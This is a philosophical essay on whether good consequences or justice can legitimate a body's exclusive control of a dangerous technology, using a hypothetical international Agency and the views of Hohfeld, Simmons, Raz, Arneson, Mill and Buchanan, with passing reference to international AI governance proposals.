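# Can Good Outcomes or Justice Legitimate Exclusive Control of a Powerful Technology?

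## What exclusive control and legitimacy mean

A body has exclusive control of a technology when it may develop and use the technology, forbid everyone else to do so, and enforce the ban. The United States proposed a version of this for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some writers now want a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research. Defenders of such plans mostly argue that one careful body would deliver the technology's benefits and prevent disasters. Whether good results can make that kind of power legitimate is an old question in political philosophy.

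Suppose that twelve states, home to 40% of the world's people, set up an Agency to run a new technology that can cure diseases but also kill millions. The Agency forbids anyone else to use the technology and enforces the ban by inspecting laboratories, stopping shipments of parts and, if necessary, disabling equipment. The Agency is the *holder* of exclusive control. The other 60% of humanity and their governments are *outsiders*, who are subject to the ban but have no part in running the Agency. Suppose also that the Agency is good at its job.

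The case is more plausible than it looks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a single global AI development project that would go ahead while everyone outside it remained under restrictions. One drawback it lists is that the project could become powerful relative to any individual state that signed the agreement. A state that had not signed would be in an even weaker position.

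### Three claims in one arrangement

The Agency claims that it may run the technology, that nobody else may, and that it may enforce the ban. These three claims need separate arguments because each can be true while the others are false. If the Agency and fifty national laboratories all ran the technology, the Agency would be free to operate but would not have exclusive control. Under a worldwide prohibition, nobody could run the technology, including the Agency. A body can also rule on what others may do without enforcing its rulings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* entry gives the example of the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system decides whether a state has broken its trade agreements and then permits the injured state to retaliate, but does not retaliate itself.

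If someone shows that the Agency's engineers are the safest operators in the world, that is a good reason to let them operate. It doesn't settle whether a second competent laboratory does wrong by starting to operate too, or whether the Agency may send people to shut it down.

Lawyers have a vocabulary for keeping such claims apart. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that judges used the word "right" for several different relations and then reasoned badly because of it. He paired each relation with its correlative, meaning the position of the person on the other side. Three of his pairs matter here. (What people now usually call a liberty, Hohfeld called a "privilege".)

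| Term | What it is | Position of the other party | The Agency's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | The absence of a duty to refrain | Has no claim that you refrain | The Agency wrongs nobody by running the technology |
| Claim | An entitlement to someone else's conduct | Has a duty to you | Outsiders owe it to the Agency not to run the technology |
| Power | The ability to change someone's duties or liberties by your own decision | Is liable to the change | The Agency adds a new method to its list of prohibited ones, and outsiders now have a duty they lacked yesterday |

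Hohfeld was writing about law, but philosophers use the same terms for moral relations. His most useful point is that a liberty does not imply a claim. He illustrated this with a shrimp salad whose owners tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to stay out of his way. The guest wrongs no one by eating the salad, but an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that he can't eat doesn't wrong him either.

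In *Quinn v. Leathem*, Lord Lindley reasoned from a man's liberty to earn his living to a general duty on everyone else not to prevent him. Hohfeld called this step a non sequitur. He thought there might be good grounds for such a duty, but whether to recognise it was "ultimately a question of justice and policy", which the liberty alone could not settle.

To infer from "the Agency may run the technology" that "others must leave it to the Agency" is to repeat Lindley's mistake, and arguably to make a larger one. Lindley inferred only a duty not to get in the man's way, whereas exclusive control requires others to abstain from the same activity. An outsider could build a second installation without obstructing the Agency, so even a firm claim against obstruction would not give outsiders a duty to abstain.

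A duty to abstain might instead rest on the technology's danger, but danger alone supports a ban on everyone. If any state that ran the technology would wrong the people it put at risk, then outsiders already had a duty to abstain before the Agency existed, and they owe it to those people, not to the Agency. The Agency had the same duty, unless something about it exempts it. To justify control by a single holder, an argument has to show a relevant difference between that holder and everyone else.

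### Patents, natural monopolies and the state

Some familiar monopolies resemble exclusive control but lack part of it. A patent gives an inventor a claim against others making, using or selling the invention, usually for about twenty years and only within the territory of the state that granted it. It doesn't give the inventor the liberty to use the invention. A company with a patent on a drug, for example, must still get the regulator's approval before selling it. The company also may not use force to stop someone from copying the drug, and has to go to court instead.

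A natural monopoly arises from costs. One water company can supply a town more cheaply than two, because the second would have to lay a duplicate set of pipes. The second company is at liberty to compete but would probably lose money, so nobody needs to forbid it. If the Agency were merely the cheapest operator of the technology, it would be this kind of monopolist and would not need inspectors.

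The Agency's exclusive control most closely resembles the state's monopoly of force. Adams, in *Institutional Legitimacy*, describes the state as holding a territory, claiming universal jurisdiction over it and monopolizing coercive force within it. The Agency's monopoly is narrower, since it covers a single technology, but it extends into territories where other states claim universal jurisdiction. This makes it risky to defend the Agency with the usual arguments for the state. John Locke argued that neighbours who disagree about their rights need an impartial judge and a common police. A defender of the Agency can fairly reply that states sharing a planet with this technology are neighbours too, but must then show that an Agency run by twelve of them would be impartial towards the others.

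### Belief in legitimacy, and legitimacy

An institution has *descriptive legitimacy* when people believe that its power is rightful. This is the usual sense in social science, and it goes back to Max Weber, who traced the belief to tradition, faith in particular rulers or trust in legal rules. Power has *normative legitimacy* when someone rightfully holds and exercises it, whatever people believe. From here on, "legitimacy" alone means normative legitimacy.

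An institution can be legitimate in one sense without being legitimate in the other. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses the descriptive sense and draws on the history of social media. The platforms made it easier for people to speak publicly and reach far larger audiences, but they still faced a crisis of trust because the public questioned why a few firms should set the rules. An Agency with an excellent medical record could meet the same resentment. That would make its work harder, but it would not show that the Agency lacked the right to do it.

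The philosopher A. John Simmons (1999), however, argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that if subjects' belief in a state's legitimacy were enough to make it legitimate, a state could legitimize itself by indoctrinating them. People often come to feel obligated to those who simply have irresistible power over them. This worry applies with some force to a body that controls the world's supply of certain cures, since people would be inclined to approve of it out of both gratitude and dependence.

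The two senses are easy to confuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares ways of organising the development of advanced AI, defines a legitimate process as one that "can be and is widely accepted as fair, appropriate or right" and that spreads the benefits broadly. A poll could show whether people accept a process, but whether the benefits spread broadly enough and whether acceptance would be reasonable are moral questions. The paper also says that a project led by several democratically accountable governments would face fewer legitimacy concerns than a corporate or national one. That is plausible for the citizens of those governments, but the twelve founders of the Agency could be fully accountable to their own citizens without being accountable to any of the outsiders.

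### What a legitimate holder would be entitled to

Even in the normative sense, calling an institution legitimate can mean very different things. The weakest meaning is that the institution is morally permitted to coerce people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority gives the example of an army that occupies a territory after a just war. The army does no wrong by controlling the inhabitants, but they may have no duty to obey it and may even be justified in trying to escape its control. If the Agency has only this permission, its inspectors may search for a hidden laboratory and the scientists may keep hiding it, without either side doing wrong.

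A legitimate institution may also have a claim that others not obstruct it, as states ordinarily have against one another. *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy* (van der Vossen, 2012) distinguishes a state's internal right to rule its subjects from its external right that outsiders not interfere with its domestic governance. Adams goes further and holds that legitimacy is only a right to function without coercive interference, for every institution, including social clubs. He argues on practical grounds that people disagree about which goods to pursue and which institutions serve them best, so they need a modest common standard for deciding which institutions to leave alone. The more the standard includes, the less agreement it will attract.

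On Adams's view, a legitimate Agency would have protection for its sites and staff, but it is hard to see how it would also have exclusive control. He points out that a firm may put a rival out of business through fair competition without violating the rival's right to function, and an outsider's laboratory seems much like a competing firm. Adams allows institutions only what they need to function, as opposed to "what they simply claim they need". If the Agency's lawyers argued that being the only operator is part of how it functions, they would first have to prove that it needs to be the only one.

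The strongest entitlement is *authority*, the moral power to impose duties on others by telling them what to do. Philosophers usually take these duties to be content-independent, meaning that the order itself creates the duty, whatever its merits. If the Agency had authority over an outsider state, that state would have to shut down its installation because the Agency told it to, even if its own scientists thought the Agency was mistaken. A state may have this authority over its subjects, but foreigners normally owe it only non-interference. The Agency therefore wants from outsiders something that a fully legitimate state can usually demand only from its own people, which is one reason defences of state power don't apply to the Agency without modification.

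Legitimacy also differs from justice, though theorists disagree about how. Roughly, justice concerns the arrangement people live under, including who gets what and whose rights are secure, while legitimacy concerns the standing of whoever imposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two views. John Rawls thought legitimacy was the weaker requirement, because just institutions are always legitimate and unjust ones can be too. Philip Pettit thought a state could have either one without the other. In his view, a state is just if the order it imposes promotes its citizens' freedom from domination (subjection to a power that can interfere with them at will), and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way.

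If the Agency distributed its cures strictly by need, more fairly than any government ever has, but had gained control by a blockade, Pettit could call the distribution just and the Agency illegitimate. Other theorists treat legitimacy as a minimal standard of justice, and Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, observes that contemporary liberals have tended to deny, openly or by implication, any meaningful distinction between the two. The distinction matters because if legitimacy meant only justice, fair distribution would give the Agency its right to rule by definition.

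### A good institution and its hold on you

For arguments from results, the most important distinction is Simmons's between justifying an institution and showing that it is legitimate. He argues that justifying the state means showing that some achievable type of state is morally acceptable and preferable to the feasible alternatives. By the same test, the Agency must not be wrong in itself and must compare well with the *baseline*, which might be several holders, several regulated holders or no holder at all.

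Legitimacy, for Simmons, is an institution's exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to coerce them if they do not. It depends on the institution's past dealings with each of them, and Simmons follows Locke in holding that each must have consented. He compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers very well, but this does not entitle it to enrol you as a customer and send you a bill, even if it cannot survive without unwilling customers. Even if you have a general duty to support good institutions, you have it towards all of them, so it does not pick out one as your ruler. This is known as the particularity problem.

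The main opponent, Immanuel Kant, held that people cannot enjoy or respect one another's rights outside a state, so each person has a duty to enter one and accept its laws. On this view, the reasons that justify the state are also reasons each person must obey it. Simmons replies that if others already live securely under common laws, one person who stays out and respects their rights does them no injury and poses only a minor threat.

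That reply is much weaker when the person who stays out has a machine that can kill millions. An outsider who declines the Agency's medicines is like the reluctant customer, but one who builds its own installation is not, and Simmons lets institutions resist active attempts to undermine them. He also says that states may demand from the unwilling only what one person could demand of another if there were no states. A demand not to be exposed to catastrophic risk seems to qualify, but anyone could make that demand, including of the Agency. So Simmons's premises may well allow the Agency to stop dangerous use by others, but they do not obviously allow it to stop safe use or to reserve for itself the right to decide which uses are safe.

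How much this weakens the argument from results depends on which entitlement is in question. Simmons grants that justification and legitimacy are much closer when legitimacy means only a permission to coerce. Good results might be enough to give the Agency that permission, but authority over outsiders would require more.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power as one party's ability to affect another's interests, options and beliefs. He measures it by its degree, how much of a person's life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. The Agency's power covers a small part of life, but the stakes are life and death and the whole world is subject to it. Lazar writes about the use of AI systems to govern people, but the standards he applies are general. He argues that the power of some over others always invites objections on behalf of individual freedom,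 social equality and collective self-determination. An answer to these objections has to address what the power is for, how the holder exercises it, and who the holder is.

Lazar illustrates the "who" question with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace contacts, and the apps could work properly only on a system that Apple and Google had designed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He argues that the decision belonged to public health authorities, even if the companies chose correctly.

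Lazar concedes that enough good may override the objections to a holder's power, but thinks it cannot fully resolve them. Someone who believes good results can legitimate power can reply that freedom, equality and self-determination are themselves outcomes, so a holder can be judged by whether it promotes or damages them. Much of the disagreement among theories of legitimacy is over whether this reply works.

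Those theories fall into four broad families. On consequentialist accounts, power is legitimate because of the overall good it produces, such as welfare. On justice-based accounts, legitimacy depends on how far an institution secures justice, for example by protecting basic rights. Consequentialist accounts are called *instrumentalism*, as are justice-based accounts on which only an institution's outcomes count. Under proceduralism, legitimacy depends wholly or partly on how decisions are made and who takes part. On rights-based accounts, power is legitimate only if it respects rights people already have, often including a right not to be ruled without their consent.

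## Accounts that justify power by its good consequences

Consequentialist accounts of legitimacy hold that exclusive control is legitimate if its outcomes, measured by some standard and counted for some group of people, compare well enough with some baseline. The accounts differ on the standard, the group and the baseline, so the Agency can be legitimate under one account but not another.

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), Richard Arneson holds that a society ought to have whichever political system would produce the best consequences, judged by impartial moral principles. He leaves open what makes consequences good, whether pleasure minus pain, a fair spread of well-being, or the distribution of resources. Other instrumentalists, such as Brinkmann, tie legitimacy to justice. Whatever standard they use, instrumentalists have to assume that people can identify the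 ideal outcome independently of the procedure that leads to it, as Fabienne Peter observes in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008). Otherwise the Agency could never fail, because it could define success as whatever its council decided.

A consequentialist would answer Lazar's objections to concentrated power by counting freedom and equality among the good consequences that can justify it. To make this argument about domination, Arneson imagines a regime that could interfere with anyone but is firmly disposed not to, and that stops private citizens from bullying one another. If no milder regime would stop the bullying, someone who wants to reduce domination, and who minds actual abuse more than the mere power to commit it, should support this one. By the same reasoning, outsiders might be at the Agency's mercy and still suffer less domination than they would among fifty rival laboratories.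 But Arneson stipulates that his regime is harmless, and outsiders would need evidence that the Agency is harmless too.

The second blank matters a great deal for the Agency, though it hardly matters for a state that affects only its own citizens. If only the 40% of humanity in the founding states counted, the Agency could keep all its cures within those states and still easily pass the test. Arneson's word "impartial" seems to rule out counting only those people.

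The baseline is the hardest part to specify. Arneson compares a regime with its feasible alternatives, and he notes that "feasible" has more than one meaning. In the wider sense, an arrangement is feasible if people could bring it about, supposing enough of them were persuaded to try. In the narrower sense, it must win enough support from people with the beliefs and attitudes they have now. An agency in which every state had a seat might be feasible only in the wider sense, because the twelve founders would never agree to it. If we used the narrower sense, the founders' refusal would rule out the best alternative to the Agency and so help to make the Agency legitimate. That is a good reason to use the wider sense whenever the obstacle to an alternative is the holder of the power.

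### The best available, or good enough

"Compare well enough" also needs a definition. Let *V(x)* be the value of an arrangement *x*, given a standard and a group of people. On the maximising version, the Agency is legitimate if *V(Agency)* ≥ *V(x)* for every feasible alternative *x*. On the threshold version, it is legitimate if *V(Agency)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a fixed level that counts as good enough.

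The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented cases below, the standard is the net number of lives saved each year, and the threshold is one million.

| | Agency alone | Licensed national laboratories | Nobody | Maximising verdict on the Agency | Threshold verdict on the Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 million | 4 million | 0 | Illegitimate | Legitimate |
| Case 2 | 200,000 | −1 million | 0 | Legitimate | Illegitimate |

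Arneson is a maximiser. In *Debate* (2003), an earlier defence of the same view, he wrote that democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. He accepts what this implies in Case 2. He says one could defend an undemocratic regime for Canada even if it would be miserable for human rights and well-being, provided that every other system would be slightly worse.

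A maximiser's verdict can also change quickly. If the licensing scheme in Case 1 became feasible only last week, the Agency was legitimate until then but isn't now. The drawbacks of switching also count as consequences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Threshold versions are more stable, but philosophers seem to have developed them mainly in terms of justice, treating legitimacy as a minimum of justice that an institution must reach. Several arrangements can reach that minimum at once, which is a weakness here. In Case 1, the Agency and the licensed laboratories both save more than a million lives, so reaching the threshold doesn't justify the Agency in shutting the laboratories down.

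Maximising at least selects a single arrangement, unless there is a tie, but that arrangement must have better consequences than every alternative, not just better consequences than no restrictions. Arneson points out that democracy comes in degrees, so the instrumentalist must ask how democratic a society should be as well as whether it should be a democracy. Exclusive control comes in degrees too. A regulator could forbid only the largest installations, or license any laboratory that passed an inspection, and a maximiser has to compare the Agency with each of these options.

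### Bentham on laws, Mill on liberty

Jeremy Bentham rejected the idea that a social contract creates political authority because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought binding contracts are possible only because there is already a state. He held instead that a law's legitimacy depends on whether it contributes to the citizens' happiness.

This test applies to laws one at a time, so it is well suited to judging the Agency's claims separately. The Agency's safety code could pass while its ban on outside laboratories failed. But Bentham's formula, at least as the encyclopedia gives it, doesn't specify what alternative a law should be compared with. A ban on every outside laboratory may well add to happiness compared with having no rule at all, but reduce it compared with a law that licenses the safe ones.

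Critics often object that Bentham's view permits restrictions of rights that liberals find unacceptable. For example, the Agency could imprison physicists for what they know if this made enough people feel safer. John Stuart Mill tried to show that a utilitarian need not accept this. He argued that people need both individual freedom and a part in politics in order to develop themselves. Under his harm principle, restricting someone's liberty is legitimate only if the restricted action harms others. The principle would let the Agency stop an outsider from endangering the neighbours but not close an installation that harmed nobody, although its application depends heavily on how much risk counts as harm.

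Mill's case for representative government also appeals to its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, he argued that giving each person a share of power forces rulers to consider more people's interests. As some evidence for this, the entry notes that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. Mill also thought that taking part in decisions makes people active, while other forms of rule make them passive. Both arguments count against the Agency on consequentialist grounds. Outsiders have no seat on its council, so their diseases may come last even if every council member means well.

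Yet Mill made a large exception. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he wrote that "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and actually achieves it. He thought the principle of liberty applies only to people who have become capable of improving through free and equal discussion. This was a practical question for Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years while it governed much of India.

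The proviso strictly requires results as well as good intentions, but in practice the despot decides who is a barbarian, what counts as improvement and whether any has taken place. The subjects can hardly dispute these findings, because barbarians are, by the theory's definition, incapable of discussion. A founder of the Agency could similarly call outsiders "not yet responsible enough" for the technology and treat their protests as further proof.

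Mill's proposal to give every rational adult a vote, and the better educated extra votes, carried a milder version of the same risk at home. One criticism, which David Estlund calls the demographic objection, is that any test of expertise will tend to select people of similar backgrounds, whose shared biases will make their decisions worse for everyone else. This objection would clearly apply to the Agency if it recruited its experts from the universities of twelve countries. Arneson, who has no objection in principle to rule by the competent, admits that nobody knows how to construct a neutral test of moral judgement. A test can identify people who know a lot about public affairs and reason well about means and ends, but they may use those abilities for bad purposes.

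### Arneson and Wall: power goes where it does most good

Outsiders may feel that they have a right to a say in anything so important, whatever the results. Arneson thinks that nobody has such a basic right. A teaching handout called *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* reconstructs his reasoning from a 2004 paper. Any right that gives you significant power over other people's lives, he claims, can have only an instrumental justification. A right to an equal say in making laws gives you that kind of power. It therefore cannot be a basic right, which would hold whether or not it was useful. (Democrats reply that an equal say matters whatever it produces.)

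In his later article, Arneson uses the example of five strangers in danger high on a mountain who need to rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are beginners. The beginners want an equal vote on the route, but the experts, who happen to be stronger, impose their own decisions. Arneson sides with the experts because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if this makes the decision worse and imposes serious, avoidable burdens on others.

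He then adjusts the story to meet objections. He makes the mountain so tall that the descent lasts a lifetime, in reply to anyone who tolerates autocracy only in emergencies. To answer the suspicion of paternalism, he offers a version in which the beginners may leave the rope and go down alone, at slightly greater risk to themselves and without making the others worse off. This second adjustment is awkward for the Agency, because exclusive control forbids leaving the rope. An outsider whose installation might kill millions can't claim Arneson's exemption, but one with a demonstrably safe installation arguably can.

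The mountaineers have a good plan, but it is not obvious that the beginners owe them obedience. Another of Arneson's examples makes a stronger case for a duty to obey. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. All the sunbathers who can help without too great a sacrifice have a duty to do so, but only a few have lifeguard training and can organise an effective rescue. Disorganised efforts would fail, so the others must follow the lifeguards' orders to fulfil their duty. Arneson thinks people may owe obedience to an undemocratic government for the same reason, if no other kind could function in their circumstances, which he calls a "big if".

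The Agency could compare itself to the lifeguards. Outsiders surely have a duty to help prevent a catastrophe when they can do so at reasonable cost. But the argument works only if the Agency alone can organise the prevention and outsiders cannot do their part without obeying it. If running a safe laboratory is enough, a competent outsider can do their part without orders. Similarly, if there is a second trained team on the beach, the lifeguard example doesn't settle which team the sunbathers must follow.

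Arneson does not think the competent have a right to rule either. Government by experts might produce better laws and still leave people worse off, because having the vote may make citizens more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. Competence matters only to the extent that giving power to the competent has better results overall. On this view, neither outsiders nor the founders have a right to seats on the Agency's council. If exclusion drove outsiders to build hidden and badly run laboratories, the Agency's exclusive control would not be justified, however good its engineers were.

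Arneson adds in a footnote that there may be moral limits on the means people use to set up the best arrangement. The founders might be right that the Agency is the best option and still act wrongly by bombing laboratories to create it.

Steven Wall supports instrumentalism less directly. In *Democracy and equality* (2007), he argues that the ideal of political equality, on its most plausible interpretations, has no justifying force of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Arneson both judge institutions by how closely they approach an ideal egalitarian distribution, and would accept unequal political power if it led to more equality overall. If a council of twelve would send cures to the poorest countries first, while a council of all states would sell them to the highest bidder, the smaller council could be the more egalitarian choice on this view. Critics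 object that political equality is itself one of the most important kinds of equality and see no reason to trade it away so readily.

Wall (2022), in *Natural Aristocracy, Instrumentalism, Equality and Excellence*, explores a rival to instrumentalism called "natural aristocracy", the view that the people most fit to rule have a claim to do so beyond any benefits their rule brings. Wall imagines a ship with two sailors, a skilled navigator and a man who would steer just as successfully by luck. An instrumentalist who knew this would not care which of them took the helm. A defender of natural aristocracy would choose the navigator, because it is fitting for people to do the tasks they are competent at. Wall's defence of the view is mainly conditional, and he addresses it to people who already reject political equality.

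If the founders said they had earned the technology by their skill, they would be appealing to fitness, and an argument from results doesn't support that claim. Fitness wouldn't justify exclusive control anyway. A ship has only one helm, so giving it to the navigator excludes everyone else, but many laboratories can have the technology at once.

### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz offered the most influential account of how an institution could gain authority over people by doing them good. He called it the service conception, because it holds that an authority's job is to serve its subjects. The account has three main steps.

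The dependence thesis is that authorities should base their orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, gives the example of an arbitrator, whose ruling should reflect the considerations that already bear on the dispute. If the Agency closes a laboratory because its waste could poison a river, it acts on a reason that the laboratory's owners already had. Protecting the founders' drug companies from competition would not be such a reason.

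Under the normal justification thesis, you have authority over me if I am likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to me by accepting your orders as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Jeremy Waldron, whom Rondel quotes, gives the example of the speed limit on a New Jersey turnpike. Waldron reckons he will drive more safely and efficiently by obeying it than by working out the ideal speed for every stretch of road. The reasons that apply to me include duties to other people, so an order can serve me in Raz's sense without benefiting me.

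According to the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate order replaces some of my other reasons rather than simply being weighed along with them. An arbitrator's ruling already reflects the considerations in the dispute, so if the parties weighed the ruling alongside those considerations, they would count some of them twice. Similarly, when the Agency legitimately orders a plant to shut down, its managers should let the order replace their own estimate of the risk rather than weigh one against the other.

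Under the normal justification thesis, authority can vary from person to person and from subject to subject, because it depends on whether a particular person would do better with the orders than without them on the matters they cover. Suppose that one in fifty of the containment methods the Agency approves turns out to be unsafe. State A has no specialists and gets it wrong one time in ten, while State B has a superb laboratory and gets it wrong one time in two hundred. The Agency then has authority over A on containment, but not over B. It may have authority over both on the labelling of dangerous shipments, since safety there depends on everybody using the same labels. If A and B each know their own hospitals best, neither has to obey the Agency about which patients to treat first.

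So the Agency could bind some outsiders but not others, and could bind the same outsider on one subject but not another. Its authority would be weakest over the most capable laboratories, which are its most serious competitors.

A defender of the Agency has two good replies. First, Raz's test depends on who actually does better, so a laboratory can't exempt itself merely by believing that it does. Second, even State B might comply better with its reasons by accepting a common rule, if going ahead would encourage less careful states to follow. But a common rule need not create a monopoly. It could allow anyone with B's safety record to operate, and the Agency would have to show that states would do worse by following that rule.

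Rondel mainly criticizes Raz for making political authority a matter of expertise. Expertise by its nature excludes most people and ranks the rest, which conflicts with democracy's principle of including everyone and counting each voice equally. Rondel argues that the service conception therefore cannot accept that a decision binds us partly because we made it fairly. On Raz's view, if an outsider's parliament voted to build an installation, the vote would carry authority only if parliaments of that kind tended to decide well.

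Estlund and others object that knowing better is different from being entitled to give orders. Raz discusses a financial expert who makes the right decision in 20% more cases than he does. Raz would be sensible to take the expert's advice, but it sounds odd to say that the expert could put him under a duty to sell his shares. Raz replied that this shows only that superior knowledge is not sufficient for political authority, and that it might still be necessary. This reply may save his theory, but it does little to justify the power of an agency whose main qualification is superior knowledge.

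The pre-emption thesis also has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on authority, some philosophers argue that the reasons an order supposedly replaces might together outweigh it. They think an order adds a weighty reason to obey, which other reasons can occasionally defeat. On their view, a hospital treating a thousand patients might be right to ignore an order to shut down immediately.

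### The people who lose

Suppose the Agency saves three million lives a year, but one of the laboratories it closed was about to produce a treatment for a disease that kills 40,000 people a year in a single outsider country. The Agency has no plans to work on the disease. Even counting these deaths, its overall effect is still overwhelmingly positive.

John Rawls and Waldron object that utilitarian accounts will convince only those who stand to gain from the calculation and give those who stand to lose no reason to accept it. In a passage Rondel quotes from elsewhere, Waldron says that coercion needs a justification "at least in principle, to every last individual". It is hard to see what justification the Agency could offer the 40,000, other than that other people are doing well.

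A consequentialist can answer that every option has losers. If a million people would die because exclusive control was abandoned, they would be owed an explanation too. The consequentialist can give everyone the same explanation, that their life counted exactly as much as anyone else's. This is a respectable answer to a charge of unfair treatment, but it does not obviously give the losers a duty to obey, and it might leave them free to resist.

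Another reply is to change how outcomes are valued. Arneson's approach allows a standard that gives extra weight to the worst off, or one that values an even spread of benefits. Either would make large sacrifices by a few people harder to justify, but would not rule them out. Compensation might do better. If the Agency took over the research and produced the missing treatment, the 40,000 would have little left to complain about, but they would gain nothing if it only had the means to do so.

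Christopher Wellman tries to justify a state's power to the people who lose by it. He argues that its coercion is legitimate because of "not merely the services it provides you, but the benefits it provides others". We all have a duty to rescue people in serious danger when we can, and only a functioning state can rescue everyone from the perils of life without one. By the same reasoning, the owner of a profitable laboratory should give up the profits to the Agency for the sake of millions of strangers. But duties of rescue usually have limits, and Arneson's sunbathers have to help only when the sacrifice and risk to themselves are reasonable. A parent whose child will die without the missing treatment would be sacrificing more than any reasonable limit allows. Wellman's argument can therefore justify the Agency's control to people who lose a little, but not to those who lose most.

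On Raz's account, by contrast, if making the treatment would be a better response to all the outsider country's reasons than obeying the Agency, including its reasons not to endanger anyone else, then the Agency has no authority to stop it. The country then needs no consolation, but only because the Agency has lost exclusive control over the matter most important to them both.

### Covering all three claims

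To support all three of the claims within exclusive control, the Agency's defenders would have to prove different things on different accounts.

| Account | That the Agency may run the technology | That nobody else may | That the Agency may enforce the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Its operations add to happiness | A total ban adds more happiness than a law licensing safe operators | Inspections and penalties prevent more misery than they cause |
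| Mill | Its operations do not harm others | Any outside use, however careful, would harm others | Enforcement does more good than harm, even counting what outsiders lose in freedom and self-development |
| Arneson (maximising) | The best feasible arrangement includes the Agency as an operator | Every feasible arrangement with a second operator has worse results | Enforcement is part of the best arrangement and stays within any moral limits on means |
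| Threshold version | Results are good enough when it operates | A second operator would push results below the threshold | Results remain good enough after subtracting the costs of enforcement |
| Raz | Running the technology wrongs nobody, since a liberty to operate does not require authority | Every outsider, including the most competent, would comply better with its own reasons by staying out | Using force on those who disobey has a justification of its own, beyond their duty to obey |

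The middle column is the most demanding. The Agency compares well with a reckless outsider on every account, but the ban also covers careful outsiders, so the comparison has to include them. It also has to include the harms of enforcement, which might be considerable. For example, a raid on a hidden laboratory could release what the ban was meant to contain.

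## Accounts that justify power by the justice it secures

Justice-based accounts judge a powerful institution by whether people get what they are owed. This changes the consequentialist test in two ways. First, people have some basic rights, and a larger total benefit cannot make up for violating them. Second, once those rights are secured, it matters who receives the benefits as well as how large they are.

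Suppose the Agency could operate in any of three ways.

| Policy | Lives saved a year | Who benefits | Treatment of foreign physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 million | Mostly the founding states | Detains 2,000 of them without trial to prevent leaks |
| B | 3 million | Mostly the founding states | Detains nobody |
| C | 2.7 million | Patients everywhere, according to need | Detains nobody |

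If only the number of lives counts, A is best. Under a theory that includes a basic right not to be detained without trial, A is unacceptable, and C is probably better than B because it distributes the cures more fairly. But 300,000 more people die each year under C than under B, so someone who thinks survival is itself a basic right may well hesitate to choose C.

A consequentialist could also prefer C, because Arneson's approach allows a standard that rewards an even spread of benefits. A consequentialist would find it harder to reproduce the floor, because if detention is just one more harm to weigh, enough extra lives saved will eventually outweigh it.

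Even people who agree on the floor dispute what it does. If detaining the physicists prevented a leak that would kill 100,000 people, it would arguably protect more rights than it violated. A theory that treats protecting rights purely as a goal would then allow the detentions, while one that also treats rights as a limit on the Agency's methods would forbid them.

### Buchanan's conditions

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Allen Buchanan (2002) holds that a body is legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power. A body wields political power, in his sense, when it tries to monopolise the making, application and enforcement of laws within a jurisdiction. He distinguishes legitimacy from a right to be obeyed, which he thinks virtually no government has. For example, you can have excellent reasons to comply with the law against murder without owing your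 compliance to the government that passed it.

On his view, a body that wields political power has to meet three conditions:

- It does a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone over whom it wields power.
- It protects them through processes and actions that respect those rights.
- It is not a usurper, which means that it did not gain power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler.

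"Everyone over whom it wields power" includes outsiders, because the ban binds them too, so the Agency can't pass the test by protecting only its founders' citizens. It also can't adopt policy A if detention without trial violates a basic right, because the means it uses must respect rights.

The Agency may find it harder to satisfy the rule against usurpers. A democratic outsider state might already do a good job of licensing laboratories on its own territory. If the Agency took over this job without the state's agreement, it would displace a legitimate ruler, though only on one subject. The founders could reply that the takeover is not wrongful because no state has a right to expose its neighbours to a catastrophe. This reply works if the state's laboratories leak, but not if they are as safe as the Agency's own.

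Buchanan derives his conditions from what he calls the Robust Natural Duty of Justice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a duty to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, if the cost is not excessive.
2. This is a duty of justice, and it follows from the principle that we owe all persons equal concern and respect.
3. Nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling a duty of this kind, when coercion is necessary.
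4. Fulfilling the duty requires bodies that wield political power.
5. Such a body therefore violates no one's rights merely by making people do their part, and it violates no rights in other ways if it meets the three conditions.

Libertarians would object that helping strangers is charity, so nobody may force you to do it. Buchanan imagines someone who sees that a person is about to be murdered and could prevent it, without risk or sacrifice, by signalling to a nearby policeman. If he doesn't bother, he can hardly claim to respect the victim as an equal. Buchanan concludes that failing to protect someone's rights, when doing so takes little sacrifice, wrongs that person in much the same way as violating those rights.

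If this is right, outsiders have no general right to be left alone by a body that protects everyone from the technology. But Buchanan also says that not just anyone is entitled to enforce what justice demands, so the founders need more than a worthy aim.

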